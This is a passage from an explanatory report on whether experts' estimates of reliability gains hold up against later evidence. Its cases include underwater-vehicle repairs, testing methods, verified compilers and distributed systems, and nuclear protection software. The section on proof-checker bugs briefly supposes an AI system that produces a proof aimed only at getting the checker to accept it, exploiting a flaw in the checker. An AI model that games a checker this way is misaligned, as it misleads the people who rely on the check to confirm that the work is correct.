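4. Over 20 missions, the chance that it never appears is about 88%.

Under the model, fault 46 therefore has about a 12% chance of returning at least once. If the experts had given the repair a 95% chance of working, that figure would fall to about 0.6%. One extra unit of effort improves the odds as much as raising the stated probability by 13 percentage points.

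The same formula gives strange answers for other faults. Three faults had a stated probability of 0.5 and an effort of 24, and the model puts their chance of appearing on a given mission at about 1 in 29 billion. Fault 1 had a stated probability of zero and an effort of zero, which the model converts to an even chance of appearing on each mission. At that rate it would have appeared about ten times, but it appeared once. The coefficients describe a loose pattern in these data and are unsuitable for calculating the risk of another vehicle.

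Brito and Dawson conclude that the engineers' stated probability alone is not an adequate substitute for the actual probability that a fault won't recur, though they found it a stronger predictor than effort. They don't report a model that uses only the stated probability, so it is hard to tell how much including effort improves the prediction.

All five faults that returned had an effort of 4 or less, and none of the 30 faults with a higher effort returned. This is weaker evidence that effort mattered than it first appears, since three of the five had not been repaired and had low effort mostly for that reason. Of the 40 repaired faults, two returned, and both were among the 11 with the lowest effort. If effort made no difference, this would happen about 7% of the time.

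The unit of effort is also doubtful. Brito and Dawson define it as person-months, but the values add up to about 1,270, which would be more than a century of work for one person. Many values are multiples of eight, so they may be hours. The panel also recorded the effort after the missions, but an expert making a forecast would have to guess it.

Still, Brito and Dawson's explanation is plausible. Experts may assume a thorough repair, while a team short of time makes a quick fix that leaves the cause in place. An organiser could ask the experts how much work they are assuming, then ask for a new estimate if the team does less.

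### Twenty unequal missions

The model treats every mission as one trial, although the missions lasted between 35 minutes and 62 hours. Six Arctic missions account for 223 of the 285 hours. Four of the five faults that recurred did so during a 52-minute mission near Vancouver, and none recurred during the 62-hour mission. Evidently, exposing these faults depended on more than time under water, so the number of missions or hours may be a poor measure of how hard the repairs were tested.

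The comparison also leaves out any faults that the repairs introduced. The panel had 32 new faults to consider at the second workshop, but Brito and Dawson don't report how many, if any, came from repairs. In the IBM records that Adams studied, one in seven corrections was itself faulty. Experts could therefore be well calibrated about whether old faults will return and still overestimate how much more reliable the vehicle has become.

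### Other vehicles and weapons

Brito and Chang (2018), in *On the Reliability of Experts' Assessments*, tested failure probabilities rather than repairs for a different underwater vehicle, Nereid-UI. They used five experts' estimates for 113 possible failures. Combining the more optimistic answers gave an 18% chance of losing the vehicle on a five-hour mission under ice, and combining the more pessimistic ones gave 45%. They compared these figures with 16 missions and concluded that the pessimists were more reliable.

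The records suggest the opposite, that the optimists were closer. Fifteen of the 16 missions succeeded, and the other ended early because of a software configuration error. The optimists' figure implies about 13 successes and the pessimists' about 9. But Brito and Chang entered 6 successes in their statistical test. They had calculated a 38% chance of exactly 15 successes in 16 missions, then multiplied it by 16 as if it were a success rate. The missions lasted about three and a half hours on average, and some only tested launching and recovering the vehicle, so even the optimists may have overestimated the risk.

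The US armed forces use estimates of repair success much more widely. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) defines a fix effectiveness factor as the fraction by which a repair reduces the rate of one type of failure. If a part fails twice per 1,000 hours and the factor is 0.8, the expected rate after the repair is 0.4 failures per 1,000 hours. When an expert supplies the factor, it is a stated gain in the strict sense.

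An 80% fix effectiveness factor and an 80% chance that a repair works imply the same average failure rate, but different chances of another failure. If the repair has an 80% chance of working completely and otherwise does nothing, the part in this example has a 17% chance of failing again within 1,000 hours. If the repair always cuts the failure rate by 80%, that chance is 33%. A single new failure would show that the first kind of repair had not worked, but it would be quite compatible with the second. Anyone comparing estimates with later failures needs to know which one the expert meant.

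In 2011 the US Army required its major programmes to plan their reliability testing with a model that includes an average fix effectiveness factor. Analysts also use these factors to project a system's reliability after its latest repairs, before anyone has retested it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) warned that the subjectivity of the factors limits the credibility of such projections when a system has fallen well short of its reliability target, and suggested further engineering analysis or testing in those cases.

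Comparisons between the factors experts assign and the failure rates measured afterwards seem rare, although a programme that retests its systems after each round of repairs should have much of the necessary data. The tests would have to use the final repair. The Department of Defense cautions that engineers sometimes install a temporary fix during testing, and that its apparent success does not show that the production version will work.

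## Testing and mathematical proof, and the defects found later

Estimates of repair success cover only known faults. Before a release, developers also want to know how many undiscovered faults remain, and they can estimate this from the share that each review or test should catch. Mathematical proof may offer a shortcut, because it can show that a whole class of faults is absent. For both approaches, most of the evidence below is about what the techniques achieved, not how well anyone predicted it.

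### From detection shares to a failure rate

Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, treat software development as a series of barriers. Stages such as design and coding add faults, and each review or test removes a share of the faults that reach it. For faults from any one source:

faults remaining = faults added × (1 − first share) × (1 − second share) × …

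The total is the sum over all sources. The shares differ by type of fault because testing a single module catches many coding faults but few mistakes in the requirements.

Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, and experts estimate that three successive stages find 60%, 50% and 50% of the faults that reach them. By those estimates, the first stage leaves 40 faults, the second 20 and the third 10. If the experts overstated each share by 10 percentage points, the stages really leave 50, 30 and 18, so the program ends up with 80% more faults than expected. The same error matters more when the estimated shares are high. If three stages each find 90% of the faults that reach them, they leave an average of 0.1 faults, but if they each find 80%, they leave 0.8, eight times as many.

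The developers might not notice the mistake, because they would expect to find 90 faults and would find 82, a difference they could easily attribute to chance. Similarly, when Bloomfield and Guerra scaled all the shares in their model up or down, the number of faults found during development hardly changed, but the number that reached the customer changed a great deal.

To get from faults to failures, they use a formula that Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, derive as follows. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of staying hidden through an operating time T. On average, it therefore adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate afterwards. If λ is high, users have almost certainly run into the fault already and engineers have fixed it. If λ is very low, the fault hardly matters. The worst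 case lies in between, at λ = 1/T, where the fault adds 1/(eT). With N faults at the start:

expected failure rate ≤ N / (eT)

Here e is about 2.718. After 10,000 hours of operation, the bound is one failure per 2,718 hours with the 10 faults in the example. With the 18 faults, the bound is one failure per 1,510 hours, and the program would need 18,000 hours to reach the bound that the experts had predicted after 10,000.

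Bishop and Bloomfield make four assumptions:

- Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others.
- People keep using the program in the same way, so each fault's failure rate stays constant.
- No two faults cause the same failure, so their rates add up.
- Engineers find and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure.

The fourth assumption is the easiest to relax. If a fault typically causes three failures before someone fixes it, the bound is three times as high. The bound also applies to the average failure rate, which the actual rate can exceed. A single fault with the worst possible rate has a 37% chance of surviving, and if it does, the actual failure rate is 2.7 times the bound.

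A change in how people use the program is a more serious problem. Bishop compared the bound with field data from a commercial switching product in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002). The product's reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use, perhaps because field trials had ended and full operation had begun. Bishop set N at 50% more than the number of faults found in the field, so the comparison tests the formula but not anyone's advance estimate of N.

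The bound is usually pessimistic, often by a factor of 3 to 10 according to Bloomfield and Guerra. An overstatement like the one in the example could therefore go unnoticed, because the program would still fail less often than the bound allows. This margin offers no protection if N is badly wrong, and Bishop and Bloomfield state that the bound is invalid once more than N faults have been found.

### Two industrial projects

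Bloomfield and Guerra tried the staged model at a company that makes safety-critical systems. The first project was a new program of about 1,500 lines. They traced each recorded fault to the stage that introduced it and the stage that caught it, then divided the number of faults found at each stage by the number found at that stage or later. The results are upper limits, because the calculation leaves out faults that had not yet been found.

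| Activity | Share of faults found in the project, at most | Industry figures |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 50%, 72% and 85% | 70–85% |
| Code and design review | 29%, 30% and 32% | 40–90% |
| Testing | 37% and 48% | 60–90% |
| Static analysis | 60% and 77% | 76–86% |

The industry figures would have been too optimistic for most stages of this project. (Bloomfield and Guerra write that all the project's shares were below the industry figures, but three of them fall within the ranges.) A coding fault that has to get past one code review, static analysis and one round of testing has about a 1% chance of surviving if the shares come from the middle of the industry ranges, and about an 8% chance with the project's best figures.

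In the full model, though, switching to the project's own shares only about doubled the number of faults predicted to reach the customer. This is probably because most of those faults were mistakes in the requirements, which the reviews and tests were much worse at catching than design or coding faults. An expert could therefore greatly overestimate code review without being far wrong about the finished product.

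The second project provided the only comparison between predicted faults and faults found in use. A model based on the first project gave a 50% chance that between 2 and 7 faults remained, with a middle value of about 4, and 5 appeared in the field. That is encouraging, but one result within a 50% range is very weak evidence of calibration, and more faults may have appeared later. The prediction also came from a model fitted to records, so the comparison doesn't test an expert's estimate of the reliability gain.

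Bloomfield and Guerra point out a further risk in multiplying shares together. A team that is under pressure or working on an unfamiliar problem may both make more mistakes and review its work less well. The projects that start with the most faults would then also have the weakest barriers.

### Testing for faults and testing on typical use

In the staged model, a tester who finds half of the faults gets the same credit whichever half it is. But how testers choose inputs affects which faults they find. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two approaches mathematically. In debug testing, testers look for inputs that are likely to make the program fail, such as extreme values, or try to exercise every part of the code. In operational testing, they pick inputs at random in the same proportions as in real use.

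If a fault causes a failure on a fraction q of real uses, and each test has a chance d of revealing it, then after t tests the fault adds an average of q(1 − d)^t to the program's failure probability. In operational testing d equals q, so testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures in real use first. In debug testing d depends on the tester's intuition. A tester may do much better than chance, or may look for the wrong faults.

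For example, a program might have one fault that causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 uses and 50 faults that each cause a failure on 1 in 1,000,000. Its failure probability is then 0.00105 per use. The debug testers might be good at finding the 50 faults that rarely cause failures but poor at finding the one that causes them more often.

| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one test reveals the common fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
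| Chance that one test reveals a given rare fault | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average number of faults found in 2,000 tests | 49 | 1 |
| Average failure probability after repairs | 0.00082 | 0.00019 |
| Reduction in failure probability | 22% | 82% |

The debug testers find 49 of the 51 faults, but their program fails more than four times as often as the other program. Frankl and colleagues call this the debugger's nightmare, because testers can go on finding and fixing bugs for a long time without doing much good.

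Debug testing can also do better than operational testing. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one fault that causes a failure on 1 in 1,000 uses and 19 that each cause a failure on 1 in 10,000. Debug testers are good at finding the first fault and very poor at finding the others. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves an average failure probability of 0.00226, slightly lower than the 0.00250 left by operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, operational testing leaves 0.0007 and debug testing leaves 0.0019. An expert who states the gain from a test campaign should therefore also state the number of tests and how testers will choose them.

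A correct average can still mislead someone choosing a testing method. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) describes two hypothetical methods. The first leaves programs with an average failure probability of 0.010, and the second leaves them with 0.015. But 4% of the programs tested with the first method have a failure probability above 0.025, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those tested with the second. A regulator who needs every program to be below 0.025 would therefore prefer the second method.

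This work is all theoretical, and neither paper compares testers' predictions with results. Frankl and colleagues describe a deeply rooted belief among testers that looking for bugs is a cost-effective way to make software reliable. Developers who followed the Cleanroom method believed nearly the opposite and generally did no debug testing. Studies had not settled which view was right by 1998. Both beliefs are about which method works better and include no percentages, so nobody can score their calibration.

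### A verified compiler

Testing leaves an unknown number of faults, so an assessor with good reason to think a program has none can promise much higher reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate how much earlier operation a program needs, in the worst case, to have an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. With five faults at the start it needs 2,437 hours, and with one fault, 298. If there is already an even chance that the program has no faults, it needs no earlier operation. They add that convincing arguments for such a belief are hard to construct, and that it might be wise to test as if there were one fault anyway.

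Formal verification is an obvious basis for such an argument, and CompCert is one of the best-known examples. It is a compiler that translates source code in the language C into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined, the translated code behaves as the source code should (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*). The proof depends on the correctness of several things, including the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, the software that checks the proof, and the tools that turn the verified design into a working program.

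In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, compared the outputs of the compiled programs, and treated a compiler as probably wrong if its result differed from the majority's. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

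Six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, however, were in code that the proof did not cover. This code was in the front end, which reads and prepares the source program. Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. They did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the oversized values. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, although they found bugs there in all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code bugs, after about six years of processor time spent on testing.

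Researchers at Seoul National University later found two bugs in CompCert while proving that it also correctly handles programs whose files are compiled separately and then linked, as C programs often are. One bug made version 2.4 produce a program that printed 2 instead of 0, because CompCert's analysis of read-only memory was wrong when it covered only one of the linked files.

CompCert's makers say they have proved it "exempt from miscompilation issues". The early front-end bugs would contradict this claim if it described the whole compiler, but the test results support it for the parts the proof covered. The claim includes no probability, so its calibration cannot be scored either.

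### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes of distributed systems, in which several computers have to keep their copies of the same data consistent. The prototypes' developers had proved that the code correctly followed a protocol, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none.

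They did find 16 other bugs:

- Eleven were in the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and disks. For example, Verdi's developers had assumed that a server would always receive a client's request in one piece, and a request that arrived in parts crashed it.
- Two were in specifications. One concerned whether IronFleet may carry out the same request twice, and its developers did not accept that this was a bug.
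- Three were in the verification tools. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report any code as verified, even code containing a statement known to be false. A second bug, a mismatch between software libraries, made that program crash.

Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four mature systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a protocol bug survives verification only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verification tools.

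But those 12 were among 555 reported bugs. A proof that prevented every protocol bug would have removed about 2% of them, and most of the others were in storage and management tools. In the compilers GCC and LLVM, 55% of the bugs that Yang and colleagues could assign to a part of the compiler were in the middle end. They found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end. Neither percentage measures the gain from proof, because Csmith is designed to target the middle end and the four mature systems had many features that the prototypes lacked. Still, an expert who correctly estimated the gain from verifying a compiler's middle end could be wrong by a factor of more than 20 if they applied the same percentage to a distributed protocol.

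Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that proofs should be compared with other techniques at the same cost. A team that skipped the proofs could have spent the time on more testing, and the study can't show which would have produced more reliable software. The objection applies to almost any stated reliability gain, because the size of the gain depends on what the team would have done instead.

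### Defects in verified code in 2026

Recently reported defects in verified code often involve the same boundary between proved and unproved parts. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. *The Verification Facade* (2026), by Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, later reported a total of 16 across six projects by the libraries' developers. These included wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, which are unproved assumptions that make it possible to prove false statements.

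Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports and disputes the developers' statement that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Part of the two sides' open quarrel seems to be about definitions. If a program perfectly matches a wrong specification, one person may call the verified code correct while another counts a bug.

According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, HACL*, an older library, contains 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and has had several bugs in nine years of use. Nobody knows how many bugs it would have had without the proofs, so this record, though it seems good for so much code, doesn't provide a percentage gain.

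AI systems now write verified programs too. The developers of the programming language and proof checker Lean (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved it correct. Under the theorem they present, compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, up to a size limit. The guarantee is useful but narrow. A program that stored the data without compressing it could satisfy the same theorem, and the theorem doesn't cover damaged files, because no compressor produced them.

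*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, which means feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The results, quoted under the same title at jmason.ie (2026), cover 105 million runs with no memory errors in the application code. If the inputs had been typical of real use, the formula for failure-free testing would give 95% confidence in fewer than one such error per 35 million runs. But fuzzing inputs are chosen to cause trouble, so the result is better evidence of robustness than of everyday reliability. The tests, which relied heavily on the AI model Claude, found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow, which is a read or write past the end of a block of memory, in the runtime software that every compiled Lean program depends on.

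Proof checkers can have bugs too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed a very short bogus proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and the developers have since fixed it. It does not undermine genuine proofs, such as the 13-million-line one that Anthropic had published, because only proofs that use the bug are at risk. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the checker used for CompCert, but think it highly unlikely that honest developers would accidentally trigger one in a way that hid a compiler fault. That argument is weaker when the proof comes from an AI system whose only goal is to get the checker to accept it. A second, independently written checker would help, and Lean already has several.

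AI may also change the record of software without proofs by finding defects that years of testing and use have missed. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. In the kirancodes.me post that followed, the author argues that the cost of finding security bugs is collapsing. Such discoveries can show that a team overestimated the share of defects it had found. Suppose a team found 90 defects in a program and believed that this was 90% of them. If an AI model later finds another 50, the team had found at most 64%.

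How much a fault reduces reliability depends on who is using the program. A fault that ordinary users would meet once in 5,000 years adds almost nothing to the failure rate, and under Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions it can safely stay in the program. But an attacker who knows about the fault can trigger it every time. An estimate of reliability gain based on typical use may therefore be badly wrong for attacks, even if it is accurate for accidental failures.

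## Twelve assessors judging a nuclear safety function

A nuclear regulator has to decide whether a finished protection system is good enough, and the number of faults removed from it isn't enough to decide this. Assessors therefore state a failure probability per demand, often without enough test data to calculate one. This probability also implies a reliability gain. If every demand would cause an accident without the system, a system that fails on 1 in 100 demands prevents 99% of those accidents.

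The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 each cover a factor of ten in the average failure probability of equipment that acts only on demand:

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Accidents prevented, if every failure causes one |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
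| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

### Nine believers and three doubters

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, report an experiment with twelve experts from several European countries. All of them were familiar with safety-rated systems, and some had spent many years developing or assessing them. They judged a single safety function from a public case study by Cemsis, a European nuclear research project. They gave their judgements at four points:

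1. after a 20-minute presentation of the system and the safety function
2. after each expert had asked for more information and received whatever was available
3. after the organisers had presented all of that extra information to the whole group
4. after a Delphi phase, in which the experts could discuss their judgements with one another

Three of the twelve assessors gave the function a very high failure probability. The other nine were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, but the average failure probability implied by their beliefs was 0.01, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1.

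These two results are consistent. For example, the nine might have given a 90% chance to values averaging 0.003 and a 10% chance to values averaging 0.073. The overall average would be 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.073 = 0.01, with nearly three quarters of it coming from the possibility they thought unlikely. People could still use the same beliefs inconsistently. One assessor could call the function SIL 2 because it probably is, and another SIL 1 because of the average. An engineer who put 0.003 into the risk calculation for the whole plant would understate the average by a factor of three.

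The doubters matter even more. If their average had been 0.3, the average for all twelve experts would have been about 0.08, close to the worst end of SIL 1. Whoever combines the answers has to decide how to treat the doubters, who make up a quarter of the panel, and we can't tell from the experiment whether they had noticed something or were just pessimistic.

Nobody knew the function's true failure probability, so the experiment can't show whether the experts were calibrated. Even if it had been known, it would have provided only one result, because all twelve judged the same function. A proper test would use many functions and check whether about nine in ten of those judged "90% likely to be SIL 2 or better" were. This seems feasible with simulated demands, but 299 per function, which would support a claim of 1 in 100 if none failed, would be too few. A function that fails on 3 in 1,000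 demands belongs in SIL 2 but has only a 41% chance of getting through 299 without a failure. The organisers would probably need a few thousand demands per function.

### Why the average exceeds the most likely value

Bloomfield and colleagues were mainly interested in the shape of the experts' beliefs. An assessor who thinks 0.003 is the most likely failure probability may also think it could be ten times higher or lower. The higher value is 0.027 above 0.003, but the lower one is only 0.0027 below it, so equal doubt in both directions raises the average above 0.003.

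They describe such beliefs with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. If the curve has its centre at μ and a spread (standard deviation) of σ, using natural logarithms, then:

most likely value = e^(μ − σ²)

average = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the second by the first gives e^(1.5σ²), and taking the logarithm to base 10 gives:

log10(average / most likely value) = 0.65σ²

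The gap therefore grows with the square of the spread. The table shows what happens when the most likely value stays at 0.003.

| Spread (σ) | Average failure probability | Chance of SIL 2 or better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.004 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 67% |
| 1.24 | 0.03 | 39% |

All three assessors would name the same failure probability as most likely. The first could reasonably call the system SIL 2, but the third's average failure probability is well inside SIL 1.

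The model explains the direction of the effect better than it fits the experts' confidence levels. In the lognormal example with an average of 0.01, the assessor is 67% confident of SIL 2 or better, whereas the experts were about 90% confident. For a lognormal distribution with the same average to put 90% of its probability below 0.01, its most likely value would have to be about 1 in 2 million, which is implausibly good for this kind of function. The experts' combined beliefs were probably more like the mixture above, with most of the probability on modest values and a small part on much worse ones.

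IEC 61508 does not specify how confident an assessor must be that software has reached a given level. It calls for 70% confidence in hardware failure data, which in the lognormal example would leave the average only just inside SIL 2. Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety assessors already tend to treat a system as SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2. They suggest reducing the claimed level by at least two when the argument rests mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a standard. A two-level reduction raises the claimed failure probability by a factor of 100, but they have no record of past claims to show that this is the right factor.

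### The worst case

Experts find it hard to describe a whole distribution for a failure probability. An assessor may be willing to state only one point on it, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest average failure probability consistent with such a statement.

Let the assessor have confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y. The doubt is x. The worst distribution puts each part of the belief as high as it can go:

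1. The part below y, with probability 1 − x, sits at y itself and contributes (1 − x)y to the average.
2. The rest, with probability x, sits at 1, meaning that the system fails on every demand. It contributes x.
3. The total is (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy.

For the nine experts, x is 0.1 and y is 0.01, so the worst case is 0.109, which is too high even for SIL 1.

The bound can never be smaller than the doubt, x. An assessor who wants to claim 1 in 1,000 and believes the true figure is below 1 in 10,000 needs x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x to be at most 0.001. This means x can be at most 0.0009, so the assessor has to be 99.91% confident. An assessor who held the same belief with 99% confidence could claim only about 1 in 99. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed to be that confident.

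Checking the calibration of such statements would be hopeless in practice. To show with 95% confidence that an assessor's 99.91% statements are wrong at most 0.09% of the time, someone would have to collect about 3,300 of them, all true. Directly supporting a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would be easier, as it would take 2,995 failure-free demands.

### Is the bound too severe?

Hardly anyone who doubts a carefully built system expects it to fail every time. If the assessor in the last example could rule out being wrong by more than a factor of 100, the doubt would carry a failure probability of 0.01 instead of 1, and 91% confidence would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues accept such a limit in principle but say it is harder to defend. As an example of total failure, Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, cite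 the Ariane 5 rocket, whose design fault made the loss of its first flight certain.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) concede in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the bound is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, so they add some failure-free operation. A system that fails on every demand can't survive even one, so each success rules out the most extreme possibilities. After 50 successes, the worst remaining possibility is roughly a system that fails on 1 in 50 demands, and even that is less likely than before.

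In their example, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case average is 0.010495 before any testing and 0.000573 after 50 failure-free demands. For the nine experts, the same calculation gives a worst case of 0.109 before testing and about 0.0108 after. Fifty demands is very few by the standards of the failure-free testing formula, and it is enough here only because most of the confidence already comes from the experts' judgments.

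However, the worst case never falls below y, no matter how long the system runs without failing. The method assigns all the belief in smaller values to y itself, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a value below y. For the nine experts, the worst case would stay at or above 0.01 even after a million successes.

Bishop and colleagues solve this by letting the expert state a chance that the system has no faults. If the nine experts' 90% had included a 10% chance of no faults, their worst case after 50 failure-free demands would be about 0.0091, just inside SIL 2. The expert would need separate evidence for that chance, such as a very simple design and some formal verification. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable defending a chance of no faults than a claim that a complex, imperfect program almost never fails.

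Researchers now call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from one complete distribution of belief and updates it with evidence. The conservative version considers every starting distribution that fits what the assessor has said and reports the least favourable result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for assessors who state probabilities for any number of ranges, including when testing produces some failures. The more ranges the assessor specifies, the closer the answer comes to that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

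They also warn that a starting distribution that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. The results assume that failures on different demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can matter a lot.

None of this work tests calibration. The method guards against what assessors leave unstated but not against errors in what they state. If an expert who claims 99% confidence is right only 90% of the time, the worst case before testing should be about 0.100 instead of 0.0105, nearly ten times as high. After 50 failure-free demands, it should be about 0.0013 instead of 0.00057, a little over twice as high. Even a short test therefore makes the result depend much less on the expert's calibration.

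### When a wide range is the optimistic error

Strigini and Wright show that if the average of an expert's range is right, a range that is too wide can be more dangerous than one that is too narrow, which is the error people usually worry about. For many safety systems, the important measure is the chance of getting through a whole service life without a failure. For a given average, a wider range generally raises the estimate of that chance, so it can make a system look safer than it is.

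For example, a system known to have a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each demand has a 37% chance of surviving 100 demands. The mixture used earlier for the nine experts, with a 90% chance that the failure probability is 0.003 and a 10% chance that it is 0.073, has the same average but a 67% chance of survival. A system with the higher failure probability would almost certainly fail within 100 demands, but there is only a 10% chance that the system is that bad. An expert who gave a needlessly wide range around a correct average would therefore make the system look safer than it is.

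This seems to conflict with the lognormal result because the two hold different values fixed. More spread raises the average failure probability when the most likely value is fixed, whereas it moves some of the belief to very low failure probabilities when the average is fixed. An organiser who wants cautious answers therefore needs to know whether the expert is giving the most likely value or the average. An engineer asked for a best guess may well give the most likely value, in which case the usual worry about narrow ranges is justified.

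### A proof on top of a test

If one line of evidence leaves too much doubt, assessors often ask for a second of a different kind. If the doubts could be multiplied, a test and a proof that each leave a 10% chance that the claim is false would together leave 1%. Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a mathematical model to see when this works in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

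The claim in their model is that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The first line of evidence is a run of 4,602 test demands without a reported failure. It depends on the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. The second is a successful verification of the system against its specification, which is of little use if the specification is wrong. The two weaknesses can be linked, because a team that misunderstands what the system should do may write the same mistake into both the specification and the oracle.

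The table gives the remaining doubt in two of their examples. The second and fourth rows come from rerunning their formulas with only the link between the weaknesses changed.

| Case | Verification alone | Tests alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, in which a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| First example without the link | 0.12 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
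| Second example as published | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| Second example with the link reversed | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

In the first example, adding the verification to the tests removes only 16% of the remaining doubt, compared with about half without the link. Multiplying the two doubts in that example would give about 0.009, a seventh of the correct figure.

Littlewood and Wright use the second example to show that another line of evidence can cut doubt by almost two thirds. They describe the example's weaknesses as positively linked, but the probabilities they list imply a negative link. The oracle has a 62% chance of being wrong if the specification is right and a 29% chance if the specification is wrong, which is an odd thing to believe. With a positive link of the same size, the second line of evidence removes only about a quarter of the doubt. An expert who takes "almost two thirds"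 as the typical gain from adding a proof would rely on an unusually favourable case.

A successful verification can even reduce confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 10,006 successful tests bring confidence in the claim to 0.9996, and a successful verification then lowers it to 0.967. The imaginary assessor is almost sure that the program has some fault, however minor, and that a faulty program would fail a check against a correct specification. When the program passes, the assessor's estimate of the chance that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to nearly 4%. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the beliefs in this example are probably unrealistic. Still, an assessor would be right to re-examine a check that a program passed unexpectedly.

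### The reduced claim at Sizewell B

British regulators faced these problems in the early 1990s while licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its primary protection system relied on software, and the safety case originally required that system to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence, despite extensive testing and static analysis.

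A review of the wider safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler, hardware-based secondary protection system for which its designers could make a stronger claim than before. The regulators accepted the software on that basis. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that the experts were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was conservative enough to treat as true. Under the worst-case bound, this would have required 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. Nobody recorded how confident the assessors were in either figure.

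After the reactor received its licence, engineers ran a large number of tests that were statistically representative of real demands. The results supported a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. This is a real check of a stated failure probability, but it is a single case, and the assessors had already made the figure ten times easier to meet. The original claim of 1 in 10,000 may also have been true, but the engineers would have needed about 46,000 failure-free demands to support it with 99% confidence.

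A government advisory group later recommended that British guidance formally recognise the importance of confidence in risk assessments. During its discussions, someone proposed that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the proposal when Bishop and colleagues wrote about it.

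### Looking for an answer in operating records

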